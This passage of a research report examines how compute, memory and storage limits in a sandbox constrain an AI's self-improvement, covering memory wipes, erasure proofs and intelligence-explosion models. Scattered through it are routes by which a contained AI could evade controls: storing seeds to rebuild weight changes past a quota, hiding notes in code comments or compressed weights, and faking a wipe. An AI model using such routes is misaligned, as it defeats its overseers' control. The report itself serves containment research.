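| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | WebArena-Lite, tasks on websites | 29.5% | 36.2% |

Some of these gains are narrower than they look. Countdown involves finding a sum that reaches a target number, so a model can improve greatly at it without becoming much more useful. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 14-billion-weight model solved about five more on one year's test and about eight more on the other. Its score on a third mathematics contest rose only from 11% to 13%.

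The AIME experiment is still close to a direct test of a memory cap. Sarkar and colleagues couldn't train the 14-billion-weight model with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, because the Adam optimizer needed more memory than their hardware had. They could train it on the same hardware with evolution strategies. This memory limit was accidental, and there is no reason to expect a deliberate one to work better.

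Saving memory can require more computation, but it doesn't always. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with over a million altered copies per update, which took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. Adjusting an existing model seems to require no extra computation. On one GPU and in the same time, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with evolution strategies and 23% with GRPO. That model's design needs unusually little memory for text, which favours evolution strategies, but the two methods performed about equally well on Qwen models, which have the usual design.

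Evolution strategies may suit agents particularly well. Reinforcement learning must estimate which of an agent's many steps led to success, and these estimates get noisier as the number of steps grows. Evolution strategies score each altered model as a whole. Zheng and colleagues compared the approaches on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells, which the model filled one at a time. Results were close with 5 or 10 empty cells, but with 15, evolution strategies scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the best run of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The test had only 32 puzzles, so the gap was about four puzzles. Zheng and colleagues also report preliminary signs that stronger models need fewer altered copies per update, which would reduce the compute the method needs as models improve.

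Under a tight speed limit, the method is still slow. Suppose each update tests 30 altered copies of the imaginary model on ten short tasks, and each task takes 500 tokens. At seven tokens per second, one update takes six hours and a hundred take about 25 days. The AIME run used 32 GPUs for 12 hours. If each GPU averaged only 10^14 useful FLOP/s, the same run would take more than four years under a limit of 10^12 FLOP/s.

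This kind of training can also damage a model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) examines how models lose earlier abilities as training continues. An operator might notice the loss in ordinary conversation, but can't rely on this, because an AI could stop after a few useful updates.

A memory cap can't block training with evolution strategies while still allowing the model to run, because both need practically the same memory. The operator has to prevent writing to the weights or set a total compute budget too small for the many tests that training requires. A chip like the HC1 would prevent Qiu and colleagues' changes to Llama 3.1 8B, which alter all the weights. If the adapters remained writable, however, an AI could still use evolution strategies to train them. Researchers have already done this with other models.

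### What stored notes add

An AI with persistent memory can improve without any change to its weights. In Zheng and colleagues' website experiments, Trace2Skill, a method for improving an agent's written instructions, or "skills", raised the 27-billion-weight model's score from 29.5% to 33.9%. Changing the weights without the skills raised it to 36.2%, and doing both raised it to 36.4%.

The skills alone therefore produced about two thirds of the combined gain, and the weight changes alone produced nearly all of it. The two routes were largely substitutes in this experiment, so an operator who blocked only one would have prevented little of the gain. However, the gain from the skills amounts to only about seven of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, so chance could easily have made it larger or smaller.

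The coding agent MemCoder gained about nine percentage points from its memory of past code changes. Gains of four to nine points are modest compared with those from rewriting a whole scaffold, but notes require few resources and apply to every later task. They can also accumulate for as long as the operator lets the AI keep them.

### Storage quotas and wiping

A quota limits how much an AI can keep, but even a small one leaves room for valuable advice. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest 10 megabytes of total storage, which would be generous for notes alone because it holds about 2.5 million tokens of English. A quota of 2,000 bytes, or roughly 500 tokens, would still be enough for some useful lessons. For example, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's useful discoveries, that an editing tool should be able to show a range of lines, fits in one sentence.

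Quotas work better against adapters. The imaginary model's half-gigabyte adapter is about fifty times the 10-megabyte quota, although a much smaller and heavily compressed one might fit. But evolution strategies can get around the quota, because the seeds and scores are enough to reproduce every change to the weights. If a seed takes eight bytes and a score four, an update with 30 altered copies takes 360 bytes, and a hundred updates to all 70 billion weights fit into 36 kilobytes. After a restart, the AI could regenerate the noise from the seeds and restore in under an hour the changes that had taken it 25 days to find. A quota can't prevent this unless the weights are also read-only while the model runs.

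The stricter alternative is to wipe the AI's memory between tasks, which Turchin proposes so that the AI can't plan over long periods. A wipe has to remove the current text and its intermediate results, along with any files, adapters and running programs the AI has created. If the AI acts in a simulated world, the operator has to reset that world too, since the AI could leave marks in it.

Some memories are harder to remove because they are part of the AI's work. A coding agent that returns to the same project every day can leave advice to itself in the comments. People also carry information between tasks, such as when they paste yesterday's answer into today's question. To limit this, the operator can give the AI unrelated tasks or have someone else rewrite its output, but both make it harder to observe sustained work.

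A wipe also doesn't erase the AI's inclinations, which are in its weights. If the same model faces the same situation every morning, it may arrive at the same plan each time without remembering it. It could also work out where an earlier copy of itself would probably have left a message. Wiping prevents the AI from building on what it has learned, but it doesn't guarantee that separate runs act independently.

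### Checking that a wipe happened

An operator can't rely on the sandbox's report that it has erased its memory, because an AI that had taken control of the software could fake it. The safest check uses hardware that the AI can't reach. Guillotine's hypervisor, for example, could overwrite the AI's memory and read it back. It could also clear the small internal stores that speed up a processor, where a model might otherwise hide information for later use. No one has built such hardware yet, so operators need another method for now.

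Computer scientists have developed one called a proof of secure erasure, originally for small devices such as sensors. It relies on the fact that random data can't be compressed:

1. The operator sends the machine enough random data to fill all its writable memory.
2. The machine stores the data, which leaves no room for anything else.
3. The operator sends a random key, and the machine uses it to compute a checksum of everything in its memory.
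4. The operator computes the same checksum independently and compares the two.

If the machine has kept 36 kilobytes of old notes, it must have discarded 36 kilobytes of the random data, and it can't compute the right checksum without them. The key has to come last, or the machine could compute the checksum as the data arrived and then discard the data. Checking a thousand random samples of the data instead would save time but almost certainly miss the gap, because 36 kilobytes is less than one part in five million of 200 gigabytes. Sending the full 200 gigabytes takes under three minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

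The wipe has to include the weights if they are in writable memory. Otherwise the AI might compress them and hide notes in the space it saved. After the check, the operator reloads the weights from a read-only copy.

The proof depends on knowing exactly how much memory the machine has. Flash disks make this difficult because they contain spare capacity that the rest of the computer can't see, and old data can survive there. A sandbox with no writable disk avoids the problem. The machine must also be unable to communicate during the check, or another computer could store the random data for it. The proof doesn't cover copies the AI made earlier and sent elsewhere, so it can only supplement isolation.

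### What an observer loses

Making the weights read-only restricts what an observer can see relatively little, because most language models already run with fixed weights. The AI can still converse, plan and write programs, and it can learn within a task from the text in its context. The observer can't see how further training would change the AI's character or abilities, which matters if the developers intend to train it further.

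Wiping persistent memory removes much more useful behaviour. An AI that starts afresh on each task can't carry a project through several weeks, learn from last month's mistakes or form lasting relationships with people. Some of the behaviour that would worry an operator most also takes time. An AI that grows resentful of its limits, gradually wins one employee's trust or waits for supervision to slacken may look harmless in any single hour.

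A compromise is to let the AI keep notes for the length of one project, in a small file that people read before each session. These reviewers can reject notes about how to work better and keep those about the project itself, though the two overlap. For example, "The tests fail unless the database starts first" is a fact about the project that also makes the AI better at its job. A rule that removed every note of this kind would leave very few useful ones.

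The operator can also measure how much the notes have helped by giving the same tasks to a copy that has them and a copy that doesn't. If scores are near 50% and the results are independent, detecting a nine-point gain with reasonable confidence takes about 250 tasks per copy, and detecting a 4.5-point gain takes about 1,000. With long programming tasks of 250,000 tokens each, even the smaller test would take almost seven months at seven tokens per second. A faster machine could finish sooner, but the operator would have to isolate it as carefully as the sandbox and wipe it afterwards.

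## Whether an AI can keep improving on fixed hardware

Fixed hardware limits how much computation an AI can do, but better software lets it do more with the same computation. If each improvement also made the next one quicker to find, the AI's progress could keep accelerating without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. If one could happen inside a sandbox, limits on compute and memory would affect how fast it started but might not stop it.

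Most research on this question concerns AI companies, which have begun to hand their own research over to AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's estimate that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. A sandbox has far less compute than a company and no research staff, so findings about companies need some adjustment before they apply to it.

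### The feedback loop and diminishing returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a simple model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether the second doubling comes faster than the first depends on how many papers it takes.

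| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples | Time | Papers needed, if it grows by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, progress "fizzles". If it takes one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop progress first. The tipping point is when the number of papers exactly doubles, because twice as many researchers then have twice as much work, so each doubling takes the same time.

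Eth and Davidson express this balance as the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is 63% as long if *r* is 3 and 35% longer if *r* is 0.7.

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI estimated 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly leave out new abilities and gains from scaffolding, so Eth and Davidson made a higher best guess of 1 to 4.

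They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The historical gains came while computing power was growing, which let researchers run more and larger experiments every year. Growth also made new scales possible, each with easy improvements nobody had looked for yet. An AI in a sandbox has neither advantage, so the lower range is the better guide.

Training time could also slow the loop, since companies often spend months training a leading model. Eth and Davidson reply that an AI could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, it could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. That works for a company. But at 10^12 FLOP/s, training a successor to the imaginary model with 70 billion weights would take 19,000 years, and it would still take more than 600 years after a 30-fold gain.

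Software can improve a lot even when each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times as good. An operator therefore can't be reassured just because *r* is below 1, since the time the first doubling takes matters at least as much.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research takes computation as well as researchers, because finding out which ideas work requires experiments. Fixed hardware limits those experiments, so extra AI researchers help only as far as more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

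Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well labour can replace compute. It is the percentage by which companies increase compute per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute limits output no matter how much labour is added.

Suppose labour and compute carry equal weight, and a laboratory that produces one unit of research gets a hundred times as much labour with the same compute:

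| Elasticity | Research with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 35 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computation and labour can replace each other in AI research (the elasticity of substitution). They used spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to wages, to check how far the companies shifted towards it. They got opposite answers from the two models they tried.

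Counting all research compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that doubling the relative price of labour leads a company to use six times as much compute per employee. Counting only experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs gives −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all. The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive, even as each operation became cheaper.

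If the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

The data can't show which model is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, but the less favourable model depends on that number. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats the conflict between the two results as the main unsettled empirical question about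 whether self-improvement can continue.

### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Sceptics have borrowed an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers worked on it. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher limit.

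The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods. Given more time, companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and the measured elasticity moves closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

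The estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one as it would if they were all median.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so an AI can run more experiments on the same chips. This may not help if only experiments near the size of the largest models count, because those models grow as algorithms improve. Davidson counters that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. An AI could also turn to improvements that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding, so a compute shortage would have to block those too to stop the AI from improving.

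The argument about experiments needing less compute applies well to a sandbox, where an AI may be working on a scaffold or a small model whose size doesn't change. The argument from the past decade is weaker, because the number of researchers and the total supply of compute both grew rapidly and could have hidden a bottleneck. Davidson also considers a ceiling below ten times the present pace implausible, but this judgment is based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not measurements.

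Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. At those values, a hundred times as much labour makes research 6 to 10 times faster in the table's example. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year, without more hardware.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite, that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. They measure ability by the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, four years later than if compute kept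 growing at its past rate.

If compute stopped growing, progress in this model would continue, but its percentage rate would fall towards zero. Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose larger versions used more training compute but the same algorithms. Time horizons grew with compute roughly as predicted. The check doesn't show whether labour can replace experiments, because the researchers assumed that it can't.

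### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

Many of these models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, this means that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this example to argue for a model that separates what AI can do from how efficiently it does it.

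Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do, so getting better at a task it can already do counts as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli holds hardware and the number of human researchers fixed.

Neither efficiency nor capability alone can sustain an explosion. If an AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that only people can do limit total research output. With the elasticity between tasks that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, an AI that could do half of the tasks could never raise research output above about six times what people could manage alone, even if it worked infinitely fast. If an AI only learns more tasks, it has to spread the same compute over all of them, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow even as new ideas become harder to find.

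Tadepalli calculates a return for each of the two, similar to Eth and Davidson's *r*. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. The inputs are continuous yearly growth rates, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

Efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45, using unrounded inputs

Efficiency has grown at about 0.92, and the research staff of leading AI companies at about 0.86. In the formula for capability, 1.93 is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The 0.46 is the share of this growth that comes from software. The 1.31 describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity between tasks.

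All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each one at random from a plausible range.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, because it has the lower return in 80% of simulations. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

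The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the 49% figure applies only if those researchers never have to wait for compute to run an experiment or train a model. It also leaves out AI that fully automates research or has better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

One source for the efficiency estimate is particularly relevant to a sandbox because it separates gains that depend on scale from those that don't. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. They were able to explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain corresponds to a growth rate of only 0.09 a year.

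If that were the right rate for a sandbox, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and doubling all the research so far would raise efficiency by only 7%. This is an extreme case, because changes that help large models most can also help smaller ones. But an AI whose hardware never grows still shouldn't be expected to improve at the full historical rate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how strong the feedback loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

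This is consistent with the estimates of *r* above 1, which describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Chan and colleagues cite later values of 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation.

### What past discoveries cost in compute

Historical discoveries offer more direct evidence of what researchers can do with little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations needed to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

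About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A sandbox can have much less compute than eight H100s. Together they perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 8,000 times the 10^12 FLOP/s that gives the imaginary model seven tokens per second. The table uses Barnett's estimates to compare a single H100 at full speed with a sandbox limited to 10^12 FLOP/s.

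| Innovation | Operations | One H100 | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours | 3.4 months |
| AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 hours | 7 months |
| Transformer, the basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 11 hours | 15 months |
| RMSNorm, a cheap way to keep values in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 38 hours | 4.3 years |
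| FlashAttention, a faster method for a central step | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days | 20 years |

An operator who allows even one H100 allows enough compute to make some of the field's most important discoveries. At 10^12 FLOP/s, the experiments behind those discoveries take months or years.

The real requirements could be higher than Barnett's figures, which leave out failed experiments, earlier research that an innovation built on, and later work to confirm it in larger models. They could also be lower, because the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. For example, FlashAttention gives mathematically the same result as the method it replaced, so an AI could check most of its benefit in a few short runs without training whole models.

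A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, but some of them needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. An AI with one chip couldn't test a method like this properly, but it would also have no use for it.

Barnett's caps apply to each innovation separately, but many teams worked in parallel for years. An AI in a single sandbox would have to do all the work in sequence. It would also need new ideas, since its training data already covers the Transformer. The compute used for new ideas has been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations.

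### From small experiments to large models

An AI with little compute can test training ideas only on small models. Whether it can use the results to improve a model of its own size depends on how well they carry over to larger models. Chan and colleagues regard this as an open question and say the answer could decide whether compute holds back a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI forecast certain features of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method performs at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new method still helps at that scale. Gundlach's results suggest that the benefit of an innovation can change greatly with scale, so small experiments could miss ideas that would help larger models and favour ones that wouldn't.

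An AI in a sandbox would have to extrapolate much further than OpenAI did. At 10^12 FLOP/s, the sandbox can perform about 2.6 × 10^18 operations in thirty days. Training the imaginary model took about 230,000 times as many. The AI could therefore train one experimental model a month with about 1/230,000 of its own training compute, or ten if it could learn something useful from models trained with about a two-millionth.

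Changes to a scaffold or to notes don't have this problem, because the AI can test them directly on itself.

### Agents that do research on a fixed budget

In March 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a program that lets an AI agent do research on a single GPU. The agent edits one file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. Every experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes (Karpathy, 2026). If the model then predicts unfamiliar text better than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour.

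*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut training time by 11% on a model somewhat larger than the one it had experimented on, so the improvements transferred to at least a slightly larger scale. The agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so its discoveries didn't make it a better researcher.

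*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study with three tasks. People set up each task but didn't choose or repair any of the 1,197 trials. Software that the agents couldn't edit measured the results.

| Task | Trials | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: predict text with a model of at most 16 megabytes, trained for ten minutes on eight H100s | 900 | 0.81% lower error |
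| NanoChat-D12: train a small language model within a fixed time | 200 | 38.7% higher benchmark score |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible | 97 | 4.59% less time |

The starting points probably explain much of the difference. In Parameter Golf, the agents started from the best public entry in a competition, so people had already found many of the easy gains. In NanoChat, they started from an ordinary public recipe. One agent replaced a slow routine, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text within the same limit, which is the feedback loop on a small scale.

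Parameter Golf also shows diminishing returns. The first 200 trials lowered the error by 0.73%, and the next 700 brought the total reduction to only 0.81%. In a separate run of 200 trials, agents that couldn't see the results of earlier trials lowered the error by 0.33%. An operator who erases an AI's experimental records could therefore slow this kind of research considerably, although a single run of each kind is weak evidence.

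Ning and colleagues say that the agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer. That kind of progress can continue for a while, but a fixed stock of known techniques runs out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues that a self-improving system's gains over a few generations don't show that later generations will arrive sooner, because ideas become harder to find and checking them can take more resources.

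These budgets are small for an AI company but large for a tightly constrained sandbox. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does as much computation in an hour as a machine limited to 10^12 FLOP/s does in 17 days.

| Research | H100 time | Time at 10^12 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment in Karpathy's program | 5 minutes | 33 hours |
| 700 such experiments | 58 hours | 2.7 years |
| One Parameter Golf trial by Ning and colleagues | 80 minutes | 22 days |
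| All 900 trials | 1,200 hours | 55 years |

These times don't include the agent's own thinking. Karpathy's program is meant for agents such as Claude or Codex, which usually run on a company's servers. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents had 12 hours on one H100 to improve a model with four billion weights, but they could also call outside models at up to two million tokens per minute, about 4,800 times the sandbox's seven tokens per second. A sandboxed AI has to fit its thinking and its experiments into the same allowance, so describing the task as "research on a single GPU" greatly understates the compute needed.

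An AI could save compute by predicting the results of some experiments instead of running them all. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes AI researchers that learn from a model trained to predict how experiments turn out, which reduces the number of real runs. The times in the table could therefore be too long. Prediction could save a lot of compute in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, because testing a single idea there can take hours of GPU time (*Athanor*, 2026).

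### One sandbox instead of a company

In models of a software intelligence explosion, the acceleration usually starts with a very large number of AIs doing research. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a leading company's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Eth and Davidson assume that each copy of an AI writes about ten words per second. At that rate, a sandbox producing seven tokens per second runs about half a copy.

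A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. Suppose a thousand researchers are responsible for that progress, and the AI in the sandbox is worth one of them. If a thousand researchers achieved a thousand times as much as one, the AI would need 500 years for its first doubling. In practice, they achieve less than that. If they achieve only about 32 times as much as one, the first doubling would take about 16 years.

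Even with *r* at 2, the next two doublings would take about 11 and 8 years. A process can meet every condition for an explosion and still be far too slow to matter in a sandbox that runs for a month. An AI ten times as productive as a human expert would shorten the first doubling to a year and a half, which is still slow, but a long project could last that long.

The calculation assumes that the AI starts with software as good as any in the world. If it starts with a poorly designed scaffold or untuned code, the first few doublings could be very quick, as they were for the self-improving coding agents. In a small sandbox, these easy gains are a more realistic danger than endless acceleration. An operator can remove many of them by tuning the software as well as possible before the run, then setting the limits to suit the tuned version.

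The AI also has no colleagues to do the tasks it can't. In Tadepalli's model, people do these tasks, and research output falls to zero if nobody does them. In real research, an AI can often do a task badly or work around it, but one that lacks an important skill may still be stuck until someone outside supplies what is missing. People can do this by accident, for example by fixing its code, giving it a recent paper or telling it which of two ideas looks better. An operator who wants to know how far the AI can improve alone has to record such help.

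In Tadepalli's model, better efficiency leads to an explosion because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. A sandbox operator could remove that advantage by capping tokens as well as FLOP/s, a restriction no company would want. Faster software would then no longer give the AI more time to think. The cap would have to cover every model in the sandbox, including any the AI builds. The AI could still improve itself by learning to use each token better, but not by running more copies or running them faster.

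## Keeping behaviour rich under tight limits

An operator could stop almost all self-improvement by giving an AI too little computation to do anything. To avoid going that far, the operator has to know how much behaviour a limit still allows, and should measure this by things two observers could count and agree on.

### What counts as rich behaviour

Variety is the number of different actions an AI uses, which can be much smaller than the number available to it. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese lakeside town and gave them 19 kinds of action. Business owners could change their prices, but did so only about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 actions.

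A long plan has many steps between an action and its intended result. Learning shows up as performance that changes with experience, and social interaction shows up as exchanges that change what another agent does.

Novelty is harder to count. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) wanted artificial life to evolve structures or processes that its creator had neither designed nor foreseen. By that standard, novelty depends on what the creator expected, so an operator should write down what they expect before the run starts.

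| Behaviour | What an observer can count | Effect of a tight total budget | Effect of a tight memory cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Different actions the AI uses | Rare actions may never appear | Fewer tool descriptions fit into the AI's text |
| Long plans | Steps from an action to its intended result | Plans longer than the run stay unfinished | The AI loses track of earlier steps |
| Learning | Change in performance with experience | Less experience to learn from | Lessons disappear with the text or notes that held them |
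| Social interaction | Exchanges that change what another agent does | Fewer agents, or shorter lives | Less room for each agent's history with the others |
| Novelty | Behaviour missing from the operator's list | Fewer chances for unlikely events | Smaller populations |

A speed limit doesn't have to reduce any of these, provided the AI lives in a closed simulation.

### Slowing the world along with the AI

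In a closed simulation, the operator controls the clock and can make the world wait for the AI to finish thinking. The AI then does the same computation and sees the same events at any speed. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, because we notice time mostly through events happening relative to each other. The same is true of slowing down. A rate limit therefore doesn't change the AI's behaviour, but observers wait longer to see it. If the simulation runs at a hundredth of real-time speed, a simulated week takes almost two years.

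This works only if the AI can't see a real clock. With several agents, the order in which they act also mustn't depend on which one finishes thinking first. In the lakeside town, the world's clock advances in steps of one simulated hour, and the agents wake and act at different moments within each step. An operator could wait to end each step until all the agents had acted in a fixed order, so a slower processor would only make the step take longer to run.

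Slowing the simulation gives the operator more time to react, but it doesn't change how much an AI improves per simulated day. An AI that rewrites its scaffold every simulated evening at full speed will still do so at a hundredth of that speed. An operator who checks the sandbox once a day can then make 100 checks between rewrites.

The equivalence no longer holds once the agents have contact with the outside world. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that keeps New York time and gives its agents live weather, news and internet access. If those agents ran at a hundredth of their normal speed, a New York day would pass in about 14 minutes of their time. Someone who took a minute to answer a message would seem to them to answer in just over half a second. The experiment would then be testing something different, namely how the agents cope with a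 world that moves too fast for them.

Akkil and colleagues note that an operator can switch the live signals off. The operator could also record the weather and news and replay them at the AI's pace. But nobody can record a person's replies to the AI in advance, so conversations with real people will always limit how far the operator can slow the simulation.

Waiting longer doesn't get around a limit on total compute. The agents in the lakeside town used 21.5 billion tokens over 41,328 simulated hours, or about 5,200 tokens per agent per hour, including the text they read. At that rate, a budget of 10^17 FLOP would let the hypothetical model with 70 billion weights run a single agent for less than six simulated days, so the agent could not finish a plan that took a week.

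A memory cap can also rule out this behaviour entirely. The town's agents handled an average of about 4,200 tokens per model call. A cap of 141 gigabytes would leave the imaginary model room for only about 3,000, so it could not support the same behaviour even if it ran more slowly.

### What evolved in 60,000 bytes

Some very small programs have produced surprisingly varied behaviour. Ray's Tierra system began with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Ray released it into a 60,000-byte block of memory, which had room for 60,000 instructions. The copies took turns on the processor, and random errors changed some of their instructions. Whenever the memory was about 80% full, a "reaper" removed programs, mostly older ones and those that made many errors.

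Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single changed bit turned the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that had no copying routine. These offspring could still reproduce by using a neighbour's routine, because Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it.

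Other programs then evolved immunity to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved later and used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. They drove the parasites to extinction and gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups, which cheating programs then exploited. Ray had not designed any of these behaviours into the original program.

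Ray's laptop, with a 20 MHz processor, ran about 12 million Tierra instructions per hour. Within 100 million instructions, programs of about a dozen sizes coexisted. Running that many instructions would have taken the laptop a little over eight hours, or 6 × 10^11 clock cycles. The imaginary language model uses about that many floating-point operations to write four tokens, although a floating-point operation isn't quite the same as a clock cycle.

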